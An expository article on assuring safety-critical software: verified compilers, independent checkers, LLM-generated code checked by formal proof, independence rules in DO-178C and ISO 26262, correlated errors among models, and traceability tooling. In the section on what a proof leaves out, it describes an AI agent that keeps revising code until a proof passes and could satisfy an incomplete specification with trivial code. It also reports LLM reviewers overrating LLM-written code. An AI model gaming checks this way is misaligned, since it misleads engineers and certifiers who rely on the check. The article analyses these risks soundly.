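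CompCert is an optimising C compiler whose developers proved that the code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. The Rocq proof checker rechecks the whole proof each time someone builds CompCert from source.

MTU Friedrichshafen used CompCert for a diesel engine controller. The engines drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants, with up to 7 megawatts per unit, which supply the core and cooling systems if the grid fails. According to a *User story* from AbsInt, which sells CompCert, the controller performs only safety functions. *CompCert* (2018), by Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, describes how MTU replaced its existing compiler and gained certification credit under IEC 60880, the nuclear standard for the most critical software. The paper is mainly about the tool qualification strategy, so CompCert's correctness proof supported the qualification case but didn't replace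 it.

Aviation has been interested for longer. Airbus engineers were among those who evaluated CompCert for Level A flight control software, as Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues report in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. More recently, Aerospace Innovations announced that the compiler was qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. The announcement is promotional, but it explains the commercial appeal. If the compiler preserves what engineers proved about the source code, those proofs can replace some of the tests on the compiled code.

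*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) points out a gap in CompCert's proof: unproven code turns the compiler's internal memory-copy instruction into assembly. The paper also cites studies that fed randomly generated programs to compilers and found bugs in CompCert at a rate orders of magnitude lower than in ordinary compilers. That seems a good reason to trust CompCert more than other compilers, but not to stop testing the code it produces.

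### Checking the output instead of the generator

By 2009, CompCert's developers had worked on it for four years. Few companies can do that for every tool, and a tool that searches for a good answer is especially hard to prove correct. It is often much easier to qualify a small program that checks every answer the tool produces.

Framatome's nuclear control platform, TELEPERM XS, runs systems that shut down a reactor or keep it within limits. Control engineers draw diagrams from more than 100 types of ready-made, qualified blocks. Every later stage is automatic, and Berard and Kreckel say that the process doesn't permit anyone to intervene. A generator writes C code from the diagrams, a verifier compares the code with them, and CompCert compiles the code only if the verifier finds no discrepancy.

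The generated code is long but simple, mostly a list of calls to the blocks and the data that passes between them. The verifier reads it and makes four comparisons:

- **Blocks:** the code contains every block in the diagrams, with the right type and settings, and no others.
- **Inputs and outputs:** the hardware connections and network messages match the specification.
- **Wiring:** every signal has the right source and destination, including any "not" on the line.
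- **Order:** each block runs after the blocks that feed it.

The verifier checks only the order that the wiring requires, because an adder and a comparator that don't depend on each other may run in either order. In a feedback loop, every block would have to run before the others, so no order would work. The verifier therefore splits the loop's delay block in two, because the block's output belongs to the next cycle.

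Framatome also requires that the verifier share no source code with the generator, so that one hidden fault can't affect both.

Berard and Kreckel are using the same idea to speed up the compiled code. The generator produces long runs of small memory copies, which CompCert handles poorly. They added an untrusted program that looks for neighbouring copies to merge. A formally proven checker confirms that the merged version does the same thing, so they didn't have to prove that the search is correct.

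*Efficient and Trustworthy Tool Qualification for Model-Based Testing Tools* (Brauer, Peleska and Schulze, 2012) applies this approach to RT-Tester, which generates tests from a model of how the system should behave. The tool works in four steps.

1. Engineers build the model. In Peleska's simplified Airbus example, a cockpit switch sets the seat-belt signs to off, on or automatic. In one configuration, the automatic setting turns them on when the nose gear is down or the slats on the wings are extended.
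2. The generator picks a situation to test, such as the signs coming on in automatic mode, and searches for inputs that lead to it.
3. It writes a test program with those inputs and the expected outputs. The rig runs the program on the real equipment and logs what went in and what came out.
4. The replay tool runs the logged inputs through the model. It compares the model's outputs with the logged ones and works out which situations the test really covered.

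The search in step 2 is the complicated part. The generator writes the problem as one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ Φ(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Φ(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ G(s₀, …, sₖ)

Here s₀ to sₖ are successive states of the model. I requires s₀ to be a valid starting state, Φ requires each step to follow the model's rules, and G describes the situation to reach. A constraint solver looks for states that satisfy all three conditions, and the inputs in those states become the test.

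If a bug in the solver or the generator leaves the landing gear up, the signs stay off, the faulty test program checks that they are off, and the test passes. The signs are also off when the test is replayed on the model, but the replay shows that they never came on in automatic mode, so the test isn't counted as covering that situation. If the gear does come down but the aircraft's software wrongly leaves the signs off, and the test program still records a pass, the replay detects the error because the model turns the signs on and the log shows them off.

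Brauer and colleagues therefore don't have to qualify the constraint solver or the part that writes test programs. They still need strong evidence that the replay and the log are correct. Logging the intended inputs instead of those the rig actually sent would invalidate the check. The replay would also be less convincing if it used the same code as the generator to read the model.

Timing complicates the comparison between a system's outputs and the model. Peleska describes a car's indicator lights that flash for 340 milliseconds and go dark for 320, and no real system will match those times exactly. Engineers therefore set how far each output may differ from the model, and how early or late it may change. If they allow too much, they can miss a real fault.

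Peleska, who is affiliated with the maker of RT-Tester, wrote in 2013 that industry had used the tool for about 15 years and that it had been qualified for aircraft, car and railway systems, though its model-based functions were newer. By 2018, the company had run model-based test campaigns for Airbus. The tool also links tests to requirements automatically and regenerates them after a change, which is slow to do by hand.

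People still have to build the model, and Peleska says this takes significantly more skill than writing test programs. Airbus's experts found that tests generated for coverage were usually too narrow to show a complete function at work, especially in demonstrations for the authorities. For those demonstrations, experts choose realistic scenarios and the generator fills in the inputs.

Peleska's reading of DO-178C is strong evidence that regulators do not reject automation. The standard's criteria for adequate tests are the same whether a person or a program wrote them. Generated tests are acceptable if they cover the requirements and the code, and if a person or a qualified tool has verified them. One weakness is that aviation rules, unlike rail rules, do not require an assessment of how many faults the tests would find.

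### Language models as the untrusted part

Because an LLM is hard to qualify, it looks like a good candidate for this arrangement.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE on this principle. An LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, reads written requirements and produces a Java program, with a record of which part implements which requirement. FORGE then converts the program into formal models for three proof tools:

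- **Dafny** checks that each change of state satisfies its contract.
- **FDR4** checks that the controller can't get stuck or go round in an endless internal loop.
- **Isabelle** checks that every state has a possible next step and that certain conditions always hold.

When a proof fails, FORGE turns the failure into a correction request, such as "give this mode a way out", and the LLM revises the program. The researchers did five full runs of FORGE on each of three robot controllers. They also had the LLM write each program ten times without feedback.

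| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Where the ten first attempts failed | Rounds needed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot that avoids obstacles | 23 | 221 | Dafny (10) | 2 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | Dafny (7), compiler (1), model conversion (1), FDR4 (1) | 2 or 3 |
| Robot that searches for a gas leak | 81 | 618 | Compiler (10) | 2 or 3 |

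All 15 runs with feedback passed every check, while none of the 30 first attempts did. But many of these failures are weak evidence about safety, because all ten ground-robot programs used a name that clashed with a reserved word and none of the gas-leak programs compiled. A further experiment gave stronger evidence that the proofs found problems ordinary checks had missed. When the LLM got only the errors from compilation and model conversion, all 15 programs still failed at least one of the proof tools.

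The gas-leak robot has a final state in which it does nothing, behaviour that Wei and colleagues call benign. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this state, but Isabelle rejected it because no step was possible, so the LLM had to add a step that does nothing.

The bigger weakness is that FORGE derives the contracts from the Java program, not directly from the requirements. If the LLM misreads the distance at which the robot should turn, the contract is likely to contain the same wrong distance, and the proof will succeed. Tests that copy their expected results from the code have the same problem. FORGE checks that every requirement has some code linked to it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones.

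The checker is also fairly large, with about 9,000 lines of scripts that convert the Java program into the formal models. Nobody has yet shown that the models always mean the same as the program. Wei and colleagues describe proving this and qualifying the tools as substantial future work. They add that certification would also need validated requirements, independence, configuration management, evidence about the development process, and a review of the whole safety argument. They present FORGE's output as something for an engineer to review.

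The division of labour works for LLMs, but FORGE has demonstrated it only for finding errors, not yet for earning certification credit. A version that took its contracts from separately reviewed requirements would have a much better case for that credit.

Companies already sell products that combine AI-written code with proof. One is AdaCore's GNAT Foundry, which uses SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language designed for proof. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (2026) says that the product "proves every line". That could mean different things, because SPARK has several levels of proof. Silver shows that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero. Gold also proves chosen properties, and Platinum proves that the program does everything its specification requires.

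AdaCore's own experiments had mixed results:

- On control software for a simulated rover, an AI agent reached Silver by itself, but AdaCore calls the Gold proofs "a mixed result".
- An agent translated part of a drone software project from C++ into SPARK. When AdaCore asked how far it could then take the proof automatically, the answer was "not very far". The project had no comprehensive or rigorous requirements.
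- The strongest claim is in AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello*, which says that AI wrote three standard cryptographic functions and proved them to Platinum "with no human guidance". It started from formal specifications that the US National Security Agency had already written.

The maker reported these results itself, from demonstrations rather than certified products, and three projects are too few for firm conclusions. But the best result came where somebody had already specified exactly what the code should do, and the worst where nobody had. Most manufacturers of brake controllers and infusion pumps don't start with a complete formal specification. Writing and reviewing one will probably take up more of the remaining work as AI gets better at proofs.

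### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show that a program meets its specification even if the specification is flawed. The requirements for MCAS let it rely on one sensor, so proving that the software met them would not have made the aircraft safer.

An incomplete specification is especially risky when an AI agent keeps revising a program until the proof succeeds. If the specification contained only the interlock's "only if" requirement, the agent could write `deploy = false;` and the proof would succeed. Specifications can also be empty by accident. An early version of FORGE generated some conditions that were just "true", which any program satisfies. Wei and colleagues added a check that rejects these conditions, but incomplete ones are much harder to detect.

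Proofs also depend on assumptions about things outside the proven code. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists steps that remain after a successful SPARK proof, including checking the generated code, validating its runtime behavior, and considering faults in the prover. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, part of its SPARK process, assigns some of the prover's assumptions to human peer review, such as those about how SPARK code interacts with ordinary Ada code.

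The interlock's proof, for instance, covers only the variable W, so it still holds if the driver software misreads the wheel sensor. Running the contract as a check during a test wouldn't catch the error, because the contract uses the same wrong value of W. Engineers still need the rig test that sends a signal to the real input pin.

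## Independent checking and human responsibility

Proofs and tests can't detect errors in the contracts and expected results they rely on. Someone has to find these errors, and the person who made them is the least likely to do so. For the most critical software, safety standards therefore require independence, which means that someone other than the author checks the work. This makes it hard to get certification credit for a pipeline in which one AI model writes, tests and reviews the code.

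### What counts as independent

Under DO-178C, verification is independent if the person who verifies an item isn't the person who developed it. The aim is to stop a single misunderstanding from affecting both the product and the check. A tool may replace the human verifier if its check is equivalent, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. In quality assurance, the checker also needs the authority to make sure the team corrects problems.

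People often confuse independence with three other things:

- **A second run of the same check.** If a programmer codes the interlock as `(W && L) || M` because they misunderstand the maintenance switch, tests that they write with the same understanding will pass however often they run.
- **A different tool.** A second test runner might catch a fault in the first one, but it will still compare the reverser's behaviour with the same wrong expected result.
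- **A different organisation.** DO-178C doesn't require another company or even a separate reporting line. A colleague at the next desk can be independent, while an outside contractor whose engineer writes both the code and its low-level tests is not.

The person who writes tests from the low-level requirements, the detailed ones that programmers code from, should not also write the code. But the person who wrote the design or the code can write tests from the high-level requirements, because more people usually help to write those requirements.

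Sources disagree about how many objectives need independence. The table below gives the figures in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* alongside another common count.

| Software level | All objectives | With independence (Rapita Systems) | With independence (other common count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 5 | 2 |

The lower count seems right because it matches the objectives marked in the standard's tables. At Level A, 25 verification objectives and five quality assurance objectives require independence. At Level C, only the five quality assurance objectives do, so programmers may verify their own code. Even at Level A, more than half of the objectives don't require independence.

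The car standard, ISO 26262, has four grades of independence for its "confirmation measures", which are reviews of important safety documents, audits of the process, and a final assessment of functional safety.

| Grade | Who does the check | Where it applies to audits and the final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, if the company does the check at all, which the standard recommends | ASIL B |
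| I1 | Someone other than the author | Not used for these, only for some document reviews |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior | ASIL C |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and release authority | ASIL D |

IEC 61508 sets the minimum independence of whoever assesses functional safety. The assessor must be an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or new.

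LDRA, which sells verification tools, argues that a properly qualified tool can meet the independence requirement without a second person. This works best when both things being compared are precise. A qualified program could compare the interlock's code with its diagram, as the verifier in Framatome's nuclear platform does, but it could not check whether the engineer who drew the diagram had understood the interlock's requirement.

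Qualifying the tool may also require independence. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains in *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) that, at the two strictest tool levels, the tool's developer should not write the cases that check it in its working environment. Pothon notes that DO-178C gives no guidance on replacing one qualified tool with two dissimilar ones, and that authorities may take different views.

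### When one model does everything

A second check helps less the more often the checker repeats the author's mistakes. Suppose the developers of a large system misread 100 of its 10,000 requirements. A checker who also misreads 1% of requirements, independently of the developers, will miss about one of those 100 mistakes. A checker who shares half the developers' misunderstandings will miss about 50, and even a perfect record on the other 9,900 requirements would not show the problem.

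If one LLM writes the code, the tests and the review, it may repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. It can also copy a mistake from its own earlier output. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters. They had five models write short Python programs and kept the ones that ran but gave wrong answers. They left out faults that more than half of the reference tests exposed, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find.

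Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the code, and 25% when it started fresh with only the task description.

Once a model could see the code, adding the task description made no statistically significant difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check and correct its own tests increased the number of tests from 4,374 to 7,789, but they still caught fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

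The better tests caught more faults even though they covered no more of the code and often triggered the faulty behaviour less. This suggests that their expected results were more often right.

This supports keeping the code away from the model that writes the tests, which is an easy precaution. But without access to the code, the model's tests still missed three quarters of these faults. The researchers didn't have a different model write the tests, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining problem comes from using the same model for both the code and the tests.

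LLMs have a similar weakness when they review code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that they were more likely to overrate code from LLMs than code from people. In 37% of the cases where a model wrongly approved a function, it failed to detect incorrect behaviour, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required.

### Shared mistakes in people and models

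People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In the best-known experiment, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 versions of a program often failed together for this reason. Students at two universities each wrote a version, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

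Six of the programs never failed in a million further tests, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed.

In one case, more than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This can be done by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but these students checked for only one of those angles. Because their algorithms differed, one program failed 231 times and another only 37, but the first failed every time the second did.

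Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry for this, not an unclear specification. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis involved both universities, so using separate organisations hadn't prevented them. The student with the most real-time programming experience also shared several faults with others.

Advocates of building several versions of a program disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it involved. The original paper covered one small problem and found that extra versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts. It did not claim that they are useless.

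In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They had 23 models each write a program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
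| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Shared failures were ten times as common as expected among the students and nearly four times as common as expected among the agents. This comparison is rough because one bad program in each group accounts for most of the expected number.

The agents' main shared mistake was also about geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents.

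Ron and colleagues then tried every combination of three programs, with the majority deciding the answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the combinations never failed. Voting removed the rare mistakes, but the combinations that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them were repeating the same common mistake.

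*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when the same model wrote all five. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, where safety engineers most need an independent check.

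Some pairs of models complemented each other much better than others. Even so, no combination beat the best single model.

Studies outside programming have found even stronger overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

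It isn't clear whether better models will be more independent checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Tan cites, compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in many ways. None of the programming experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

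Standards accept a second person as an independent checker even though people's errors are correlated too, so it would be inconsistent to reject a second model only because its errors aren't perfectly independent. The evidence supports using different models and not showing the code to the model that writes the tests.

A model's blind spot can recur in every project that uses the model. An engineer who finds a requirement odd can also ask its author what it means, while a model can do so only if its pipeline allows it. The programming experiments didn't measure how often a person and a model make the same mistake, which is the most important number for a company that has people review generated tests.

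### A check that developers start themselves

In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, describe an attempt to build independent checking into an AI coding assistant. The assistant has three tools, which generate code, edit it, and verify it against coding rules. An AI agent can call any of them, but developers can also run the verify tool themselves on any code, because the researchers believe the model that wrote the code shouldn't decide whether it needs checking.

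Nine AUMOVIO developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. The paper calls verify the most-used tool, but the evidence is weak. There were no usage logs, and in a survey that allowed several answers, verify got four of the ten selections for most-used tool, while the other two tools got three each. Four developers used the assistant every day and four rarely did. More interestingly, developers also ran verify on code that people had written.

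The researchers separately scored generated functions against AUMOVIO's existing production code. The table shows the average number of rule violations per function for one of the models, Qwen3-32B, when its instructions included the rules.

| Type of rule | Generated code | Engineers' code |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| C, architecture | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| C++, coding | 1.73 | 0.84 |
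| C++, architecture | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The generated C code scored much higher than code already running in cars, but Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that the scores overstate its advantage. The scoring program searches the text for patterns, such as a check that a pointer is valid before the code uses it. The models added such checks everywhere. Engineers often left one out because another part of the program already guaranteed that the pointer was valid, which the scoring program couldn't detect. Unnecessary checks also take up memory and make timing harder to analyse.

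The comparison was also uneven because the models had the scoring rules when they wrote the code. Nobody compiled the generated functions, ran them or checked them against their requirements, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the functions work. The developers seem to have understood this. Six of the nine said that the output followed the rules at least most of the time, but only one chose "always".

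Letting the developer start the check is sensible because an agent can't skip it, but it doesn't provide independence as DO-178C defines it. A developer who runs verify on their own code is still checking their own work, unless the tool is qualified to replace a second person. Zinovyeva and colleagues also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can miss the same defect, and they still want qualified engineers to review everything.

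### How reliable human reviewers are

Human review is a weaker safeguard than people tend to assume. In a 1978 experiment, Glenford Myers had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small program that had 15 known ones. They found about five on average, and results ranged from one to nine. Reading the code worked about as well as running it. Having two people search separately and then combine their findings worked best, which is good evidence for independent checking.

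Many of the defects that code reviewers find have little to do with safety. In 2009, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified defects found in code reviews and found that about three quarters affected how easy the code was to maintain rather than what it did.

Automation can make people less careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to events on their instruments. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those volunteers responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for volunteers without an aid. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant was much weaker than today's models, but a better one could make overconfidence worse, because reviewers would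 see fewer errors to keep them alert.

These experiments didn't involve engineers who review safety-critical tests, and those engineers have more training and more at stake. Still, the experiments make it hard to assume that a tired reviewer will catch one wrong expected result among hundreds of right ones.

EASA takes a similar view of AI in aviation generally. In its September 2026 paper, it states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. It asks that people have a clear and workable role, suitable training and a way to override the system. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

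Suppose a tool writes 10,000 tests overnight and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. The review will take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. If the schedule allows two weeks, the reviewer will have about 30 seconds per test, and their signature will be very little evidence that the tests were checked properly.

A company can make the reviewers' role more realistic by asking them to work out the expected result from the requirement before they see the tool's answer, so that they don't just agree with it. It can also hide some deliberately wrong tests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 30 out of 100, this suggests that they miss roughly 30% of real errors too, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot. The team must remove the planted tests before using the rest as evidence.

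### Who answers for the decision

Even perfect checking would not determine who is responsible for the result. In the United States, the company that applies for an aircraft type certificate must show that the design meets the rules and give the FAA a statement certifying that it does. The software team contributes an accomplishment summary that includes a statement of compliance with DO-178C. In Europe, the applicant must also declare that it has found nothing that would make the aircraft unsafe, and an approved design organisation must have an internal, independent check of the evidence behind its claims.

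The person who signs the statement usually hasn't checked the details. A senior manager can't review thousands of test results, and relies on the people who did. Independence requirements determine who may do the checking, but whoever signs must answer to the authority if the statement turns out to be false.

A delegated software engineer acts for the FAA, reviewing the plans, requirements and test results and then signing a form that either approves the data or recommends that the FAA approve it. The company whose work is under review often pays the engineer's salary. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve these engineers individually at large manufacturers and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

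A tool can't take on this role under current law. The US statute allows the FAA to delegate to a "qualified private person" or to an employee under that person's supervision. Aviation regulations define a person as an individual, a company or other organisation, or a government body, which excludes software. Other sectors also assign responsibility to people and companies. A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles, ISO 26262 calls for the name and signature of whoever is responsible for releasing the product, and European medical device makers must have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance. A program could insert an electronic signature, but the statement would still legally be the company's.

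The practical reason is that people and companies can face consequences. An authority can withdraw an engineer's delegation, fine a company or question a witness under oath. None of that would affect a program. The threat doesn't always deter people either. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and a jury acquitted the pilot the following year.

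The legal rule that a person must sign prevents full automation of the final step, but it allows qualified tools to do much of the checking before it. The rule is not evidence that people check better than machines. The signature protects the public only if the signer has enough time and evidence to judge the work, and can refuse to sign.

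## Traceability and automatically written documents

The person who signs a statement of compliance knows the software mainly through documents. In aviation, the FAA and EASA expect the developer to produce records showing that the software meets every objective for its level. Only three documents routinely go to the authority: the plan for certification, an index of the exact files and tools used to produce the release, and a final summary.

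| Document | What it contains for the interlock | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | How the team will specify, code and test, and which tools it will qualify | Object before the work starts |
| Requirements | When the reverser may deploy, and what happens if the wheel sensors disagree | Judge whether the software should behave this way |
| Test procedures | Inputs, steps on the rig and expected results | Repeat a test |
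| Test results | Measured outputs, with the software version and date | Confirm that the tests ran on the version that will fly |
| Review records | Who checked what, and the problems they found | Confirm independence |
| Configuration index | The version of every file, and the build instructions | Rebuild the same software |
| Accomplishment summary | What the team did, departures from the plan, open problems, the statement of compliance | Decide whether to accept the software |

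Writing some of these documents also improves the engineering. For example, a team must decide what the reverser should do when the wheel sensors disagree before it can document that behavior.

### One requirement, down and back

Trace links connect these records. The table shows one chain for the interlock, with made-up identifiers.

| Item | Content | Linked up to |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-7, system requirement | The reverser must not deploy in flight | The hazard assessment |
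| HLR-12, high-level software requirement | Deploy only if weight is on the wheels and either the lever or the maintenance switch is on | SYS-7 |
| LLR-31, low-level requirement | Calculate `deploy` from W, L and M in every control cycle | HLR-12 |
| Code | The line that sets `deploy`, version 14 | LLR-31 |
| TC-58, test case | In the air, lever off, maintenance switch on: expect the reverser to stay shut | HLR-12 |
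| Result 203 | TC-58 on version 14: stayed shut, pass | TC-58 |

Engineers can trace HLR-12 down to the code and tests written for it, or trace a line of code up to the requirement it exists to meet. NASA's software handbook recommends a single table that engineers fill in from left to right as the project proceeds and read from right to left for the backward trace. According to NASA, the purpose is to ensure that developers build only what is required and test all of it.

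Suppose a programmer adds a line to make work on the bench easier:

`if (bench_mode) deploy = true;`

The line does what the programmer intended, and every requirements-based test still passes because none of them enables bench mode. Tracing from the requirements to the code will never reach the line, but tracing back from the code will show that no requirement leads to it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-178C such code is a certification finding even if it works correctly. The team must delete the line or write a requirement for it, and a reviewer of that requirement would ask why anything should open the reverser without weight on the wheels. Coverage analysis would also flag the line, but only until some test happened to run it.

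Some requirements legitimately have no parent. For example, the designers might decide to ignore any change in the wheel signal that lasts less than 50 milliseconds, although no system requirement calls for this. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer must pass it to the safety engineers because the delay it introduces can create a new hazard.

A link records only somebody's belief that two items belong together. For example, the interlock also has a requirement that the reverser deploy when the conditions hold. If an engineer links TC-58 to that requirement by mistake, the trace report will show the requirement as tested, although TC-58 never opens the reverser. Tracing also can't reveal a missing requirement unless someone has already written code for it.

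### Compiling, checking and judging

Much of the work on these documents is copying existing facts, such as file versions and test results, into the form an assessor expects. A script does this better than a person, who may get bored or mistype a version number.

Checking for gaps can only be partly automated. A script can list all untested requirements in seconds, but judging whether TC-58 tests the requirement it is linked to requires understanding both.

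Judging how a problem affects safety adds information that wasn't on record before. Suppose the team knows that the cockpit light for the thrust reverser comes on half a second late. A script can copy this problem into the accomplishment summary and confirm that somebody has filled in the box for its effect on safety, but a person still has to work out whether the delay could mislead a pilot during a rejected take-off.

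### Documents generated during development

Aerospace teams mostly assemble trace tables by hand at the end of a project, as large spreadsheets that draw on the requirements database, the task tracker and the code repository. Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025), in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*, describe tools that instead produce documents at the end of every sprint, a development cycle of a month or less. The process works as follows:

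1. A programmer writes new requirements in a header file, with tags that a program can recognise, and submits the file for review.
2. The submission triggers a tool that copies the requirements into the database, IBM DOORS, which gives each one an identifier. The tool also writes a Word document about them and stores it with the header file.
3. The same tool tracks every change to the project's files, including who made it, and updates the trace tables.
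4. At the end of the sprint, someone starts a second tool, which collects the files for the finished tasks and generates the configuration index.

People review the package at each stage of development and validate it once more before it goes to the client.

So far the tools cover the requirements document and the configuration index. Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues chose these two as the hardest to create and call the rest trivial. But the accomplishment summary is unlikely to be trivial, because the developer has to justify departures from the plan and any problems that remain open.

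The researchers spent three years designing the tools with professionals at one aerospace company, some of whom had more than 20 years' experience. The same professionals validated the tools. The researchers conclude that automation drastically reduces manual effort and human error, but they report no times, error counts or response from a certification authority. The paper is therefore good evidence that a program can compile these documents in a real company, but weak evidence of how much this reduces effort and error.

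The import step can also hide extra code. If the programmer who wrote the `bench_mode` line also puts a matching requirement in the header file, the tool will give that requirement an identifier, and the line will no longer look like extra code. A reviewer then has to notice that the new requirement has no parent.

Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, automated more of the process for a small experimental system that lets either pilot disconnect the autopilot by pressing a button. The system must respond within 100 milliseconds. The team wrote the requirements in one tool and drew the design in another, which generated the code. A linking program put a stand-in for each model and test case into the requirements database, so that links could cross between tools, and highlighted any link where either end had changed.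 The same test cases ran first on the model and later on the real hardware, so the hardware tests kept the same links. An automatic report then showed which items lacked a link in either direction.

Dmitriev and colleagues estimate that their process took about half the usual effort. They produced about 30 lines of code per person per day, compared with the roughly 15 that a 2009 industry report gives for typical Level C software. This comparison favors the new process because the team met only a selected subset of the standard's objectives, dealt with no certification authority, and counted only the code that came from models. Later tests found no bugs in that code, which is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the system for its simplicity.

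They also skipped the manual check that the links were correct, because it took too long, and left it for any future certification. The workflow therefore searched automatically for missing links but did not check for wrong ones, which requires an engineer.

Lockheed Martin Aeronautics has taken the idea into production. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes the company's ArcCert tools, which run alongside its software pipelines and import project records largely automatically. Pilot projects have used them to support certification under DO-178 and a US military airworthiness handbook. Users report that preparing for certification takes less time and effort with the tools. These reports are weaker evidence than measurements, but they come from real industrial projects.

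### Recovering missing links

These tools work best when engineers record links as they work. Many older products have poor links or none, and Dmitriev and colleagues say that restarting development may be easier than repairing the links. Researchers have therefore tried to recover them with AI.

Finding traceability links is still difficult. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used three sets of Japanese requirements from one industrial system. Of the 356 true links, 42% involved an image, such as a figure or a workflow diagram. For each high-level requirement, their program picked the most similar low-level items and used a model that can read images to check whether each one was linked. On the two sets kept for the final test, its F1 score was 0.31, compared with 0.11 for an earlier text-only method. A score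 of 1 would mean no missed or false links. The program often failed to find the related text when it started from an image. Dropping the links that the model was less confident about removed false links, but also some true ones.

*TraceLLM* (2026) reports finding about 60% to 70% of the true links, and concludes that this is too few to remove human oversight. An engineer can discard a false link fairly quickly, but may have to search the whole project to find a missing one.

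Judging a proposed link seems much easier. *TVR* (2025) describes a system that does this for car requirements, using examples that engineers have marked as valid or invalid. Its accuracy on industrial data was 98.87%, according to *ReqToCode* (2026). At that rate, it would misjudge about 113 of 10,000 links. Someone would still need to review the results, but the system would be a great help in deciding which links an engineer should check first.

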